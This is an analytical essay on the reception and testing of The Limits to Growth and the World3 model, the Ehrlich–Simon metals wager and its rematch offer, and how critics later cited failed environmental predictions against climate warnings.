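The Limits to Growth gave readers some reason to expect trouble soon. Its introduction begins with a warning from U Thant, then head of the United Nations, that countries had perhaps ten years left to start dealing with such problems together. In a closing commentary, the Club of Rome insisted on a change of direction "during this decade". The discussion of minerals begins by quoting a US government report that said there was not enough gold, zinc or lead to meet demand, and that silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by the turn of the century. The book quotes this without any sign of disagreement.

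In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the United States, and for a time the book seemed to be coming true. In *Lethal Model 2* (1992), the Yale economist William Nordhaus recalled a *Newsweek* cover with an empty horn of plenty and the headline "Running Out of Everything". Environmental groups used the mineral figures to argue for conservation, so both supporters and opponents of the book misread the table.

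A month after *The Limits to Growth* was published, the economists Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross wrote in a hostile *New York Times* review that all of its simulations ended in collapse, although the stabilized runs did not. In *The Limits to Growth Revisited* (2011), the physical chemist Ugo Bardi put most of the blame for the belief that *The Limits to Growth* had wrongly predicted when minerals would run out on Ronald Bailey. Bailey wrote in *Forbes* in 1989 that it had predicted the world would run out of gold by 1981, mercury by 1985, tin by 1987, zinc by 1990 and oil by 1992.

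Each of these dates is 1972 plus the number of years in the column for growing use. Bailey left out the next column, which showed that with five times the reserves, gold would last until about 2000 and oil until about 2020. He also left out the explanation in *The Limits to Growth* that neither column described what would really happen. He repeated the claim in *Eco-Scam* in 1993, after all the dates had passed and the minerals had not run out.

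According to the engineer Jean-Marc Jancovici, people in France often say that the Club of Rome predicted the end of oil for 2000, which is roughly the date that the column for constant use would give. The Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg repeated the 1992 date for oil in *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001). When Matthew Simmons, an American banker to the oil industry, finally read *The Limits to Growth* in 2000, he was amazed to find no prediction that anything would run out by that year.

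Bardi and Simmons are right about the table, but *The Limits to Growth* does contain a warning, hardly ever mentioned by critics, that gives the year 2000. It projected that even if people farmed all suitable land, there would be "a desperate land shortage before the year 2000" if population growth and the amount of land needed per person stayed the same. Neither condition held. Population growth slowed, and because yields rose, farmers now use about half as much cropland per person as they did in 1970. The book had allowed for higher yields, estimating that each doubling would delay the crisis by about 30 years. Critics who want to show that it underestimated farmers would still find better evidence in this passage than in the gold figures.

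### The economists' objections

Nordhaus first attacked this kind of model in 1973, in "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data". His target was World2, Jay Forrester's simpler model, on which the team had based World3. He complained that not a single relationship in it came from actual data, and he compared Forrester's assumption about population growth with figures from real countries. In World2, a higher material standard of living raised the net birth rate (births minus deaths) if everything else was held constant, which did not match the figures.

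Forrester, Low and Mass pointed out in their reply, *The debate on World dynamics* (1974), that Nordhaus had taken one equation and held everything else in it constant. In the full model, food, crowding and pollution also affect births and deaths. Forrester ran the full model and got a relationship between income and birth rates broadly like the one in the data. He was right on this point. Bardi, in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018), thinks the journal that had printed Nordhaus probably refused to print the reply, but he offers no direct evidence.

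Bardi also defends the lack of curve-fitting in World3. He argues that Newton proposed the law of gravitation and then checked that it gave the right orbits, rather than deriving it by fitting a curve to data. A theory can begin this way, but astronomers could test Newton's law against the planets straight away, while World3's distinctive results lie decades in the future. Until then, readers can judge those results only by the quality of the model's assumptions.

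Some of those were guesses, as Meadows and colleagues admitted. They had almost no data on how worldwide pollution affects the length of life. They drew several possible curves, found that the choice made little difference to the model's general behaviour, and picked one in which ten times as much pollution does almost no harm and a hundred times as much does a great deal. Yet pollution ends growth in half the runs in the table above. Donella Meadows later wrote, as quoted by EncycloReader, that the team had "great confidence in the basic qualitative assumptions", though she was much less confident about the numbers.

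The most damaging objection was that the model allowed for too little technological progress. In *Models of Doom* (1973), a group at the University of Sussex led by H. S. D. Cole reran the models with different assumptions. In the original runs, recycling or pollution control improved only once, in 1975. The Sussex group instead let resources, pollution control and farming improve by one or two per cent every year, and found that they could put off the collapse indefinitely. One of them, Christopher Freeman, called the MIT work "Malthus with a computer". Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker, of the research institute Resources for the Future, made the same complaint to Congress that year, saying that the MIT model let population, capital and pollution grow exponentially, but not the means of dealing with them.

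The MIT team replied that the Sussex group had applied small-scale reasoning to a large-scale problem and had not built a better model. They added that their critics had not said exactly which inventions and social changes would deliver these steady improvements. They also argued that technology costs money, and that each further improvement often costs more than the last. In an example from the book, removing all the organic waste from a sugar factory's water would cost 100 times as much as removing 30% of it.

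Nordhaus returned to the subject in 1992, when three of the original authors published a sequel, *Beyond the Limits*. He wanted to know what it would take to reverse their result, so he wrote down a simple economy in which output depends on labour, capital, land, resources and technology. The amount of land is fixed and the flow of resources shrinks every year. If technology stands still, people get steadily poorer, as in World3. But if technology improves at a rate *h*, and people can replace scarce inputs with plentiful ones, then output per person rises as long as

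*h* > (1 − *ω* − *δ*)*n* + *λμ*

Here *ω*, *δ* and *λ* are the shares of income that go to labour, capital and resources, *n* is the growth rate of population and *μ* is the rate at which the flow of resources shrinks. Nordhaus used shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, population growth of 1% and a 0.5% decline in the flow of resources. The right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.005, or 0.0025. Technology therefore has to improve by more than 0.25% a year, and in rich countries it had been improving by 1 to 2%.

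He accepted that resources could limit growth. If every unit of output needs some minimum amount of a resource, and technology does nothing to reduce that minimum, the economy must eventually shrink along with the resource, even in a perfect market. "A price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it," he wrote. Neither his equations nor World3 can show whether any real resource is like that. He estimated that scarce resources and pollution would together slow the world's growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 1980 and 2050. He also thought it would be reckless to dismiss newer concerns, such as global warming, because earlier alarms had been mistaken.

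Bardi reads Nordhaus's 1992 paper as a retreat, because he conceded in it that the team seemed to have calibrated some of the equations to data. But a few pages later Nordhaus again complained of "the lack of any attempt to estimate the equations from actual data". He was also unfair in places. He wrote that the 1972 model allowed no pollution control, though the team had tried a run in which pollution per unit of output falls by three-quarters. They had also included prices and substitution in their separate model of chromium, though not in World3.

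The objection about technology is the strongest. Exponential growth eventually cancels any one-time improvement. If industry grows by 4% a year, it becomes about four times as large in 35 years, which cancels a three-quarters cut in pollution per unit of output. The repeated collapses therefore follow almost directly from the decision to let technology improve in single steps. Nordhaus compared this to pulling dead rabbits out of a hat after putting only dead rabbits in. *The Limits to Growth* nevertheless presented the collapses as a discovery about the world.

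Farming and mining technology has kept improving since 1972, so the Sussex assumption has fit those industries better than the MIT one. But steady improvement is also an assumption, and markets have done much less to limit pollution, because polluters often pay nothing for it. The Limits to Growth included a prediction that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, and it passed 380 a few years later.

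The argument about substitution is easy to take too far. Running out of a resource can leave people worse off than they were before anyone discovered it, if there are billions more of them and they have come to depend on it for their food. This is what happens in the standard run. *Five Tools for Going Forward*, a review of the sequel in the London Review of Books, supports the opposite claim with the economist Wilfred Beckerman's joke that the world had managed perfectly well without Beckermonium, a mineral that an ancestor of his had failed to discover. But the fact that people once lived without fertilizer made from natural gas does not make the outcome in the standard run impossible.

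In *Limits to the Growth Debate*, published only four years after the book, Gordon (1976) sensibly concluded that economic growth incontrovertibly had ultimate limits, but that nobody had proved strict physical limits were close, and he didn't think anyone could.

### Comparisons with what happened

Since 2008, several researchers have compared World3 with real-world data. Graham Turner, a physicist at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, examined three of the 1972 runs: the standard run, one with a lot of new technology, and one with a stabilized world. He compared them with figures for 1970 to 2000 on population, births, deaths, food, industry, services, resources and pollution, and the standard run fitted best. In 2014 he extended the comparison to 2010 with much the same result, and argued in the *Guardian* that the world might be close to collapse.

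Turner had to choose stand-ins for some of these quantities. Nobody knows the total amount of non-renewable resources in the earth, so he used estimates of the remaining fossil fuels. He used carbon dioxide for pollution, although World3's pollutant is a poison that kills people directly. These choices are defensible, but different ones could give a different fit.

Gaya Herrington, then an analyst at the accounting firm KPMG, repeated the exercise with the 2004 version of World3. Herrington (2022) explained that she had been worried because the run based on historical averages ended in collapse, and she wanted to know if humanity had done better since. Her 2021 study compared data on ten quantities with four runs, looking at both their levels and how fast they were changing. Two runs fitted best, one with twice the resources and one with a great deal of new technology, while the run in which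 the world stabilizes fitted worst. In both of the best-fitting runs, growth stops within a couple of decades of 2020. Pollution then causes a collapse in the run with twice the resources, but the run with new technology has only a moderate decline.

In Turner's best-matching scenario, collapse comes because resources run short. In one of Herrington's two, it comes from pollution, and in the other there is no collapse. If the data up to 2020 cannot distinguish between these scenarios, they provide very little evidence about whether a collapse is coming.

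In 2023, Arjuna Nebel and three co-authors had a computer adjust 35 of the model's parameters to match the historical data as closely as possible, rather than choosing among existing runs. The new version still overshoots and collapses, though most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. Nebel's team warned against drawing conclusions from the model's results after the peaks, because a collapse would change the relationships that the model holds constant.

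Meadows and colleagues had made the same point in 1972. They wrote that the model was valid only up to the moment when growth ends and collapse begins, since people would surely change their behaviour once things started to go wrong. A good fit to the years of growth therefore supports only the part of each run that hardly anybody disputed. Imagine counting yeast cells in a jar of sugar water. For the first few hours they double at regular intervals, whatever the size of the jar, and somebody who expects them to run out of sugar at noon will predict the same early counts as somebody who expects it at midnight. The counts begin to tell them apart only when growth slows. In the same way, a model in which technology improves forever could have matched the years from 1970 to 2010 as well as World3 did. (Models that forecast AI by extending a smooth trend have the same problem.)

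The years after a predicted peak are a better test, and some have now passed. In the main run of the 1992 sequel, as Nordhaus described it, food production per person peaks in 1994 and then falls by 40% over three decades, but it has risen instead. That run assumed no major change of policy, and it would be hard to argue that the world made one. In the standard run of 1972, food and industrial output per person both start to fall after 2015. Food per person has not fallen since then, and by United Nations figures manufacturing output per person was about a sixth higher in 2023 than in 2015. The Limits to Growth had said the timing was not meaningful, so these figures don't refute it, but they do count against the claim that the world is following the standard run closely.

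If the peak moves a few years later with every update, the model can never be proved wrong, although recalibrating a model to new data is normal and Nebel's group were open about doing so. Looking for the cause of the predicted decline would be more informative. In the standard run, industry shrinks because mining takes a growing share of the world's capital, and that should show up in economic statistics well before output falls. Mining and drilling made up less than 3% of the American economy in 1979, according to Nordhaus, and they make up less than 2% today.

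## The Ehrlich–Simon wager: terms, result and what it measured

The table in *The Limits to Growth* shows that known reserves are a poor guide to how scarce a metal is. Economists usually look at its price instead. In 1980 Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon bet on how the prices of five metals would change over ten years, and Ehrlich lost. People have since treated the result as proof that resources are not running out, and sometimes that environmentalists are not worth listening to. The bet was too short and too narrow to prove either, although the prices of the same metals over more than a century do favour Simon's view of metals.

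### The contract

The bet began with an exchange in the journal *Social Science Quarterly*. In a passage quoted by the Independent Institute, Simon asked how often a prophet had to be wrong before people stopped believing him. He offered to take the even-money bet that Ehrlich had mentioned on the end of England. More realistically, he also offered to stake $10,000 on his belief that the prices of raw materials "will not rise in the long run", as long as governments did not control them. His opponent could choose the materials, including grain or oil, and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich accepted with the ecologist John Harte and the physicist John Holdren, who later became President Obama's science adviser.

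They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. If the same quantities cost more on 29 September 1990, after allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's group would pay it. According to Human Progress, a website that argues for Simon's view of the world, Simon had reduced the stake to $1,000 because he cared about the principle, and the contract became void if the United States was at war when it ended. (American troops were already in Saudi Arabia by then, but the war with Iraq began the following January.)

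Reason's *Julian Simon* describes the bet as a futures contract in which Simon promised to sell the metals ten years later at 1980 prices. Simon took the larger risk because a price can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero. If the metals had tripled in price, he would have owed $2,000 in 1980 money, while Ehrlich's group could lose at most $1,000.

### How the sum came to $576.07

All five metals became cheaper relative to other goods. The last column gives their approximate cost in 1990 dollars, without adjusting for the 58% rise in American consumer prices over the decade.

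| | Cost in 1980 | Cost in 1990, in 1980 dollars | Real change | Cost in 1990, in 1990 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | $200 | $163 | −18.5% | $260 |
| Chromium | $200 | $120 | −40% | $190 |
| Nickel | $200 | $193 | −3.5% | $300 |
| Tin | $200 | $56 | −72% | $90 |
| Tungsten | $200 | $86 | −57% | $140 |
| Total | $1,000 | $618 | −38% | $980 |

If the metals had kept pace with inflation, they would have cost $1,580 ($1,000 × 1.58). They cost about $980, so by these figures Ehrlich's group owed about $600. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07, probably because the two sides used slightly different price quotations. That amount corresponds to a real fall of 36%, the figure that Human Progress gives. Many accounts mistakenly say that the $1,000 basket lost $576, which would be a fall of 58%. Simon won because nearly everything else became more expensive while the basket's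 price in ordinary dollars stayed almost the same. Copper and nickel cost more in ordinary dollars in 1990 than in 1980.

Tin accounts for more than a third of the loss. The International Tin Council, an organization of governments, had held up the price for decades by buying surplus tin. It ran out of money in October 1985 and the price collapsed. Tin probably did not belong in the bet under Simon's own rule against materials that governments controlled. But the collapse also partly fit his theory, since the high price had encouraged new mines in Brazil and led manufacturers to make cans from aluminium. Tungsten's price fell largely because China exported so much of it. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet*, written by a metals trader, attributes copper's fall to a new way of extracting it from ore.

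### Simon's theory

Simon explained in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) why he expected prices to fall. Suppose a growing population wants more copper than the mines can supply. The price rises, so users buy less and recycle more, mining companies look for new deposits, and inventors look for substitutes. Many of them fail and lose their money, but somebody eventually succeeds. The new mines and methods remain after the shortage ends, so Simon thought prices would end up lower than before it began. The Daily Omnivore's *Simon–Ehrlich Wager* (2013) quotes him as saying that this leaves people "better off than if the problems had not arisen".

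The ultimate resource in Simon's title is human ingenuity. Simon thought that population growth would make resources more plentiful in the long run because a larger population, though it uses more copper, also includes more inventors. Donella Meadows (1991), who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, gave examples of this ingenuity in a newspaper column about the bet: fibre optics and satellites were replacing copper wire, aluminium and plastic were replacing tin, and hard ceramics were replacing tungsten steel.

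Few economists would dispute that high prices encourage people to use less of a resource and search for new supplies or substitutes. It is less obvious that the price must end up lower than it began, because inventors may not find anything good enough. Simon inferred that it would from long records of falling prices, and he thought people should expect such a trend to continue unless they had a convincing reason to think otherwise. But he said only that prices would fall "eventually", which no single year's prices could disprove. Ehrlich's later claim that collapse would come eventually has the same defect, though in the bet both men did commit to a date.

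### What metal prices leave out

Ehrlich was unimpressed by his defeat. Meadows quotes him comparing Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich still expected the metals to become more expensive, but called that a minor point. He was more worried about the planet's declining ability to absorb the damage people do to it.

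Meadows reported another objection, that prices barely reflect physical depletion until a resource is nearly gone. Until then, cartels, speculators and recessions move them. On this view, Ehrlich should have bet on a physical measure, such as ore quality or the capital needed to produce a ton of metal. Those measures would have tested World3 better, but Ehrlich might well have lost on them too, judging by mining's shrinking share of the American economy.

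The objection about things without a price is much stronger. Simon's process starts when a shortage makes a remedy profitable, as when people can make money by finding more copper. Dirty air does not make cleaning it profitable, because somebody who finds a way to do it cannot charge everyone who breathes the air, so the process never starts. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), by a friend of Ehrlich's, applies this argument to the climate, clean air, living species and the renewal of soil. Governments can supply the missing price by taxing pollution or selling permits for it, but somebody first has to persuade them that the problem is real. Soil is a mixed case, because a farmer who lets it wash away loses money but usually does not pay for the rivers it fills with mud.

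Legal Planet is too generous in concluding that Ehrlich was ultimately right and in many respects won the bet. Ehrlich told the same friend that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to appreciate how markets bring down commodity prices, which were the subject of the bet. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in Bet On It's *Truth Serum* that a bet carries weight because both sides agree on the measure in advance, so a loser who later rejects the measure looks ridiculous. That is a fair criticism of Ehrlich, but it does not apply to readers who want to know about the climate, because they never agreed to judge it by metal prices.

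### Was Simon lucky?

The bet started at a very good time for Simon. Metal prices had mostly risen in the 1970s and were near a peak in 1980, because the Iranian revolution had raised the price of oil and of everything that takes a lot of energy to produce. Metal prices then fell along with the price of oil. Several researchers have asked who would have won if the bet had started in another year.

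Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated the bet for every starting year from 1900 to 1998, putting equal amounts of money into the five metals and measuring their inflation-adjusted price ten years later. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. The decade from 1980 was among the fifteen worst for him. They concluded that luck mattered more than skill. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, reached a similar result by treating the bet as an investment. They found that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chose his metals and amounts carefully, using what he could have known in 1980.

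Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy of Human Progress got a different answer by measuring prices in hours of work instead of dollars. If a pound of copper costs $3 and a worker earns $30 an hour, its "time price" is six minutes. They also tried leaving out bets that ended while the United States was at war, as the contract required. Hannah Ritchie's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025) compares the metals one at a time from the start of each decade to its end.

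| | Bets | Ehrlich wins | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, 10 years | 99 | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Kiel and colleagues, 25 years | 84 | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Human Progress, in hours of work | 110 | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| Human Progress, without war years | 73 | 30.1% | 69.9% |
| Our World in Data, each metal by decade | – | about half | about half |

Ehrlich's lead in the first row is weaker than it looks because the bets overlap. A bet from 1980 to 1990 shares nine of its ten years with one from 1981 to 1991, so 109 years of prices contain only about eleven separate decades. Winning 61.6% of the time is like winning seven of eleven coin tosses, and by chance one side or the other would do at least that well more than half the time. The Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking* also attributes much of Ehrlich's lead to the collapse of commodity prices after the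 First World War, since prices that low were likely to rise over the course of a bet.

Ehrlich's average gain depends heavily on the commodity boom after 2000, when China was rapidly building cities and factories. His best decade in the record was 1998 to 2008. A draft that Kiel and colleagues wrote a year earlier used prices only up to 2007 and put his average gain over 98 bets at 10.5%. Adding one more bet raised the average to 12.8%, so unless other figures changed too, that bet must have gained him roughly 240%.

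Human Progress's choices help Simon just as much. It counted the War on Terror as a war, which removed bets that ended during the boom. Measuring prices in hours of work reasonably shows how much metal people can afford, but the contract didn't use that measure, and it mostly reflects wage growth. Between 1900 and 2019, the basket's price in dollars and consumer prices both rose about thirtyfold, while blue-collar pay rose more than two hundredfold. The basket's price in hours of work therefore fell by 87%, although the metals had not become cheaper compared with other goods.

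The result also depends on the length of the bet. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run from 1980 to 2011. But Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, which leaves out tungsten, found that only copper and chromium cost more in real terms in 2024 than in 1980.

Simon was lucky to win by so much, and he could easily have lost over a different decade. The longer record still favours him. Ritchie found that the metals' real prices had changed little since 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. If Ehrlich had been right about growing scarcity, he should have won nearly every decade, and by more as the population grew. Simon's wager that raw materials would not cost more in the long run has held up for these metals so far. His stronger claim, that prices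 end up lower than before, is true of these metals only if prices are measured relative to wages.

Ritchie also wonders why Ehrlich bet on metals when most of his warnings were about food. A bet on grain would have tested those warnings more directly, but he would have lost that too, because wheat was much cheaper in real terms in 1990 than in 1980.

### The second bet

In May 1995 Simon wrote in the *San Francisco Chronicle* that "every measure of material and environmental welfare" had improved in the United States and the world (quoted in Collins, *The Simon-Ehrlich bet*). He invited environmentalists to pick any trend in material human welfare and bet that it would get worse. According to The Scientist's *Notebook*, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider replied within days, offering to bet $1,000 on each of fifteen trends.

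They bet that between 1994 and 2004 the world would become warmer, and that the air would contain more carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide and low-level ozone. Asia would emit more sulphur dioxide. There would be less fertile cropland, soil, rice and wheat, firewood and ocean fish per person. There would also be less untouched tropical forest and fewer species. More people would die of AIDS, sperm counts would fall, and the gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity would widen.

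Simon refused because he would bet on how well people lived, but not on physical conditions that might or might not affect them. He compared the offer to predicting better performances at the next Olympics and being asked to bet on the weather or the state of the track. He also thought that some of the trends resulted from bad government policy, and that pollution often rises while a country industrializes and falls once its people are rich enough to care about it. China's sulphur emissions later followed this pattern, rising until about 2006 and then dropping steeply.

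Several of the trends were poor measures of harm. People use less firewood when they get gas stoves, and a country needs less cropland per person when yields rise. But Simon had claimed that every measure of *environmental* welfare was improving, and he would not bet on that part of his claim. In an account for the American Physical Society, Schneider mocked him for excluding the ozone layer, as if its decline did not count. The Ehrlichs wrote, in a passage reprinted by Econlib (2008), that one purpose of the offer had been to get Simon to retract the claim. They added that bets were a poor way to settle disputes about the human future.

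In *Care to Wager Again?*, Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) calculated that by 2004 Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven of the bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. Excluding those three, Simon would have lost $10,000. With the latest data, the score would have been nine to three, partly because AIDS deaths had fallen sharply after a rise.

The three authors also checked the measures that Simon said he would prefer. Average life expectancy was 66.1 years in 1994, and it had risen by 2.6 years by 2004 and by 6.5 years by 2018. Food supply per person increased, and so did fish consumption when farmed fish were included. Only skin cancer went against him. They concluded that these results largely vindicated Simon's optimism. That is true of human welfare, but the physical trends mostly support Ehrlich and Schneider. People lived longer while the planet became warmer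 and lost forest. Simon thought this could continue and Ehrlich thought the damage would eventually reverse the gains, but neither list of ten-year bets could have shown who was right.

Caplan noticed how restrained the fifteen predictions were. Ehrlich had earlier spoken of the end of England, but when he had to put money on specific claims, he forecast slightly warmer weather and smaller fish catches.

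### From five metals to a whole outlook

The bet became famous through "Betting the Planet", John Tierney's article in the *New York Times Magazine* of 2 December 1990. According to the Breakthrough Institute, Tierney made Simon the hero and Ehrlich the villain. The following August, "Bully for Earth", a column in the *Los Angeles Times*, summarized the article as suggesting that the Earth was not in mortal danger and that a rising population would make life better. Nobody could infer either claim from the prices of five metals. But both men had wanted the bet to stand for something larger, and a famous pessimist paying an obscure optimist made a good story.

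In *Betting the Future of the Planet*, the last chapter of *The Bet* (2013), the historian Paul Sabin also treats the wager as a contest between two ways of seeing the world, and traces some of the bitterness of American environmental politics to it. But he does not declare a winner. He writes that the result did not prove that metal prices would keep falling or that Ehrlich's concerns about the environment were foolish.

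Sabin thinks Ehrlich's basic mistake was to expect abundance to turn steadily into scarcity, when scarcity also leads people to create new abundance. In 1994 Ehrlich and his co-authors wrote that 5.5 billion people had clearly exceeded what the Earth could sustain, and that the best number was between 1.5 and 2 billion. The world had since added another 1.5 billion, and they were living longer on average. Sabin argues that exaggerated fear of shortages has a cost, because governments respond with price controls or invest on the assumption that prices will stay high. He gives the example of Matthew Simmons, the banker who defended *The Limits to Growth*. In 2005 Simmons bet Tierney and Simon's widow, Rita, $5,000 that oil would average more than $200 a barrel in 2010. It averaged $80. (Optimists lose such bets too. Simon bet in 1996 that timber would become cheaper, and paid up the next year.)

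Sabin faults Simon for celebrating improvements without asking what had caused them. Simon liked to point out that American air and water were getting cleaner, but this was partly because environmentalists such as Ehrlich had given warnings and governments had passed laws in response. Sabin adds that Simon's optimism discouraged people from solving the remaining problems. Pierre Desrochers (2026), in *A Re-Look at ‘The Bet’ (Simon, Ehrlich, and Paul Sabin)*, objects that this makes Simon the villain and blames him for political deadlock fifteen years after his death. Desrochers has a point, since Sabin's chapter offers little evidence that Simon in particular delayed anything. But Sabin is right about the cleaner air. Manufacturers took the lead out of petrol because regulators made them, not because lead had become scarce and expensive.

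## How critics used the failed predictions against climate and other warnings

Ehrlich posted his cheque to Simon in October 1990, shortly before governments began negotiating a treaty on global warming. Since then, opponents of strong climate policy have cited his forecasts and those of his contemporaries, and some people now use them against warnings about AI. The critics usually quote an old forecast whose date has passed, link the forecaster to someone giving a warning now, and conclude that people can discount the new warning.

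### The argument step by step

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026. Eleven days later, Lasee (2026) used Ehrlich's failed predictions to criticize climate forecasters in *Paul Ehrlich’s Failed Doomsday Predictions Expose the Media’s Climate Alarmism Double Standard*. Lasee, a former Wisconsin state senator who runs a group called Truth in Energy and Climate, began with Ehrlich's warning on *60 Minutes* in 2023 that the next few decades would end the kind of civilization people are used to. He asked why anyone should trust predictions from a man who had said that hundreds of millions of people would starve and that England would not exist in 2000. He then extended the criticism to climate forecasters in general, writing, "This same pattern of failed apocalyptic forecasts now dominates mainstream climate information." He wanted the media to examine that record before anyone upended economies because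 of the latest forecasts.

Viewers had good reason to discount Ehrlich's warning in 2023, because he had a poor record with dated predictions of collapse, going back to 1968, and was making another one. But climate scientists did not get their estimates of warming from Ehrlich, so his record is evidence about their estimates only if they make the same kind of mistake. Lasee tried to show that they do by mentioning other forecasts, such as entire nations under water and an end to snow in Britain. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether climate scientists made those forecasts, and on exactly what they said.

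Critics often draw only a loose connection between failed predictions and later warnings. In September 2019 the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market group in Washington, published a list of failed environmental predictions. The Washington Free Beacon's *Decades of Failed Eco-Pocalypse Predictions* presented the list alongside the testimony that Greta Thunberg, the sixteen-year-old Swedish campaigner, gave to Congress that week. Thunberg was born in 2003, so she had no part in the forecasts of the 1970s, and she made no forecast of her own that day. She gave the committee an IPCC report and asked its members to listen to the scientists instead of her, so the relevant record was the IPCC's.

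*Earth Day 40 years of imminent catastrophe*, a 2010 opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer for the anniversary of the first Earth Day in 1970, applied the argument to the whole environmental movement. It said the "doomsters have been wrong for 40 years" and would probably be wrong again, because every generation underestimates how many ideas people have yet to discover. This reason is close to Simon's theory, and it makes the argument much stronger by identifying a mistake that new forecasters might repeat. Ehrlich and the MIT team did underestimate farmers and miners, and somebody who predicts that farmers will be unable to cope with a hotter climate may be doing the same. But human inventiveness doesn't affect how much a given amount of carbon dioxide warms the air, so the old failures have little bearing on that question.

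### From *The Resourceful Earth* to the United Nations

Simon relied mostly on long-run data rather than on other people's failed predictions. *The Global 2000 Report to the President* (1980), prepared by Jimmy Carter's administration, warned that if trends continued, the world in 2000 would be more crowded, more polluted and less stable ecologically. In *The Resourceful Earth* (1984), Simon and the futurist Herman Kahn rewrote that sentence to predict a world that was less crowded, less polluted and more stable ecologically. They were right about food, whose real price the report had projected to double, but wrong about the climate, in which they saw no signs of unusual or threatening change. The report had warned that carbon dioxide might alter the climate significantly by 2050, and the world has warmed by almost 1°C since 1984.

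Ronald Bailey, who had spread the false date for gold, made the failed predictions his main evidence against later warnings. In *Eco-Scam* (1993), he covered famine, exhausted minerals and a new ice age alongside the ozone hole and global warming, and in the subtitle he called the people who gave these warnings false prophets. For the thirtieth Earth Day, in 2000, he collected quotations from around 1970 in an article for *Reason*. Bailey (2004) was still quoting the first page of *The Population Bomb* in testimony to a congressional committee. Other writers copied his collection. FEE (2018), an article on the Foundation for Economic Education's site that its author called his annual Earth Day post, took its question and examples from Bailey.

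Bailey then changed his mind about the climate. In 2005, after researchers corrected satellite measurements that had seemed to show little warming, he wrote in Reason that anyone who still doubted global warming should give up. The Federalist's *Seven big failed environmentalist predictions* (2015) reused his old examples, complained that he had "turned alarmist", and urged him to remember how thoroughly environmentalists had destroyed their credibility. Bailey knew the failed predictions better than almost anyone, but he still accepted a new claim when the measurements supported it.

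Bjørn Lomborg has drawn a different conclusion from the same failures. In *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001) he accepted that people were warming the planet, but argued that cutting emissions quickly would cost more than it was worth. In a newspaper column, Lomborg (2025) recalled that Maurice Strong, who ran the first UN environmental summit in 1972, had given the world ten years to avoid catastrophe and wanted to end destructive economic growth. Lomborg was thankful that nobody took this advice, because growth has since lifted billions of people out of extreme poverty. This is a fair objection to ending growth as a remedy, but it applies much less to a carbon tax.

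In a 2003 lecture in San Francisco, the novelist Michael Crichton called environmentalism a religion whose believers do not change their minds when the world fails to end. He listed failed predictions, including "Paul Ehrlich: 60 million Americans will die of starvation in the 1980s." Ehrlich's figure was 65 million, and it came from one of his imagined scenarios of the future. Bailey had called it a scenario in his testimony, but Crichton presented it as a prediction.

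In *Population Bombed!* (2018), Pierre Desrochers and Joanna Szurmak argued that many of the people who warned about population in the 1970s later took up climate change, and brought with them the belief that humanity was pressing against fixed limits. This is true of Ehrlich, Strong and several others, and it may explain why they worried about the climate, but the theory of global warming is much older than their warnings. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which he thought would take 3,000 years, would warm the earth by 5 to 6°C (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, 2008).

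President Trump made the argument to its largest audiences. At Davos in January 2020, with Thunberg listening, he called climate campaigners "the heirs of yesterday's foolish fortune-tellers". He cited the overpopulation crisis predicted for the 1960s, the mass starvation for the 1970s and the end of oil for the 1990s, and said that such alarmists always wanted power over people's lives. At the United Nations in September 2025, he called climate change a con job and listed failed predictions by UN officials.

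### Honours and apologies

The critics' stronger complaint is that the failures did so little harm to the forecasters' professional standing. In 1990, the year he lost the bet, Ehrlich won a MacArthur fellowship and a share of the Crafoord Prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awards in fields that have no Nobel Prize. John Holdren, who helped him choose the metals, later became the president's science adviser. According to *Goose eggs no climate doomsday warning has come true*, a news report on the CEI list, the list's compilers pointed out that people who make such predictions often hold respected positions. After the *60 Minutes* interview, Ehrlich replied to critics on Twitter that he had received virtually every scientific honour. "Sure I've made some mistakes, but no basic ones," he wrote.

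Most people cannot check a climate model, so they look for signs of competence such as prizes and appointments. If a scientist can be badly wrong in public about hundreds of millions of deaths and still receive both, they are poor evidence that the scientist's next forecast is any good. That is a good reason to ask about the forecaster's record instead, though it does not show that the forecast is wrong. The Swedish academy gave Ehrlich the prize for research on scattered animal populations, but he cited his honours in defence of *The Population Bomb*.

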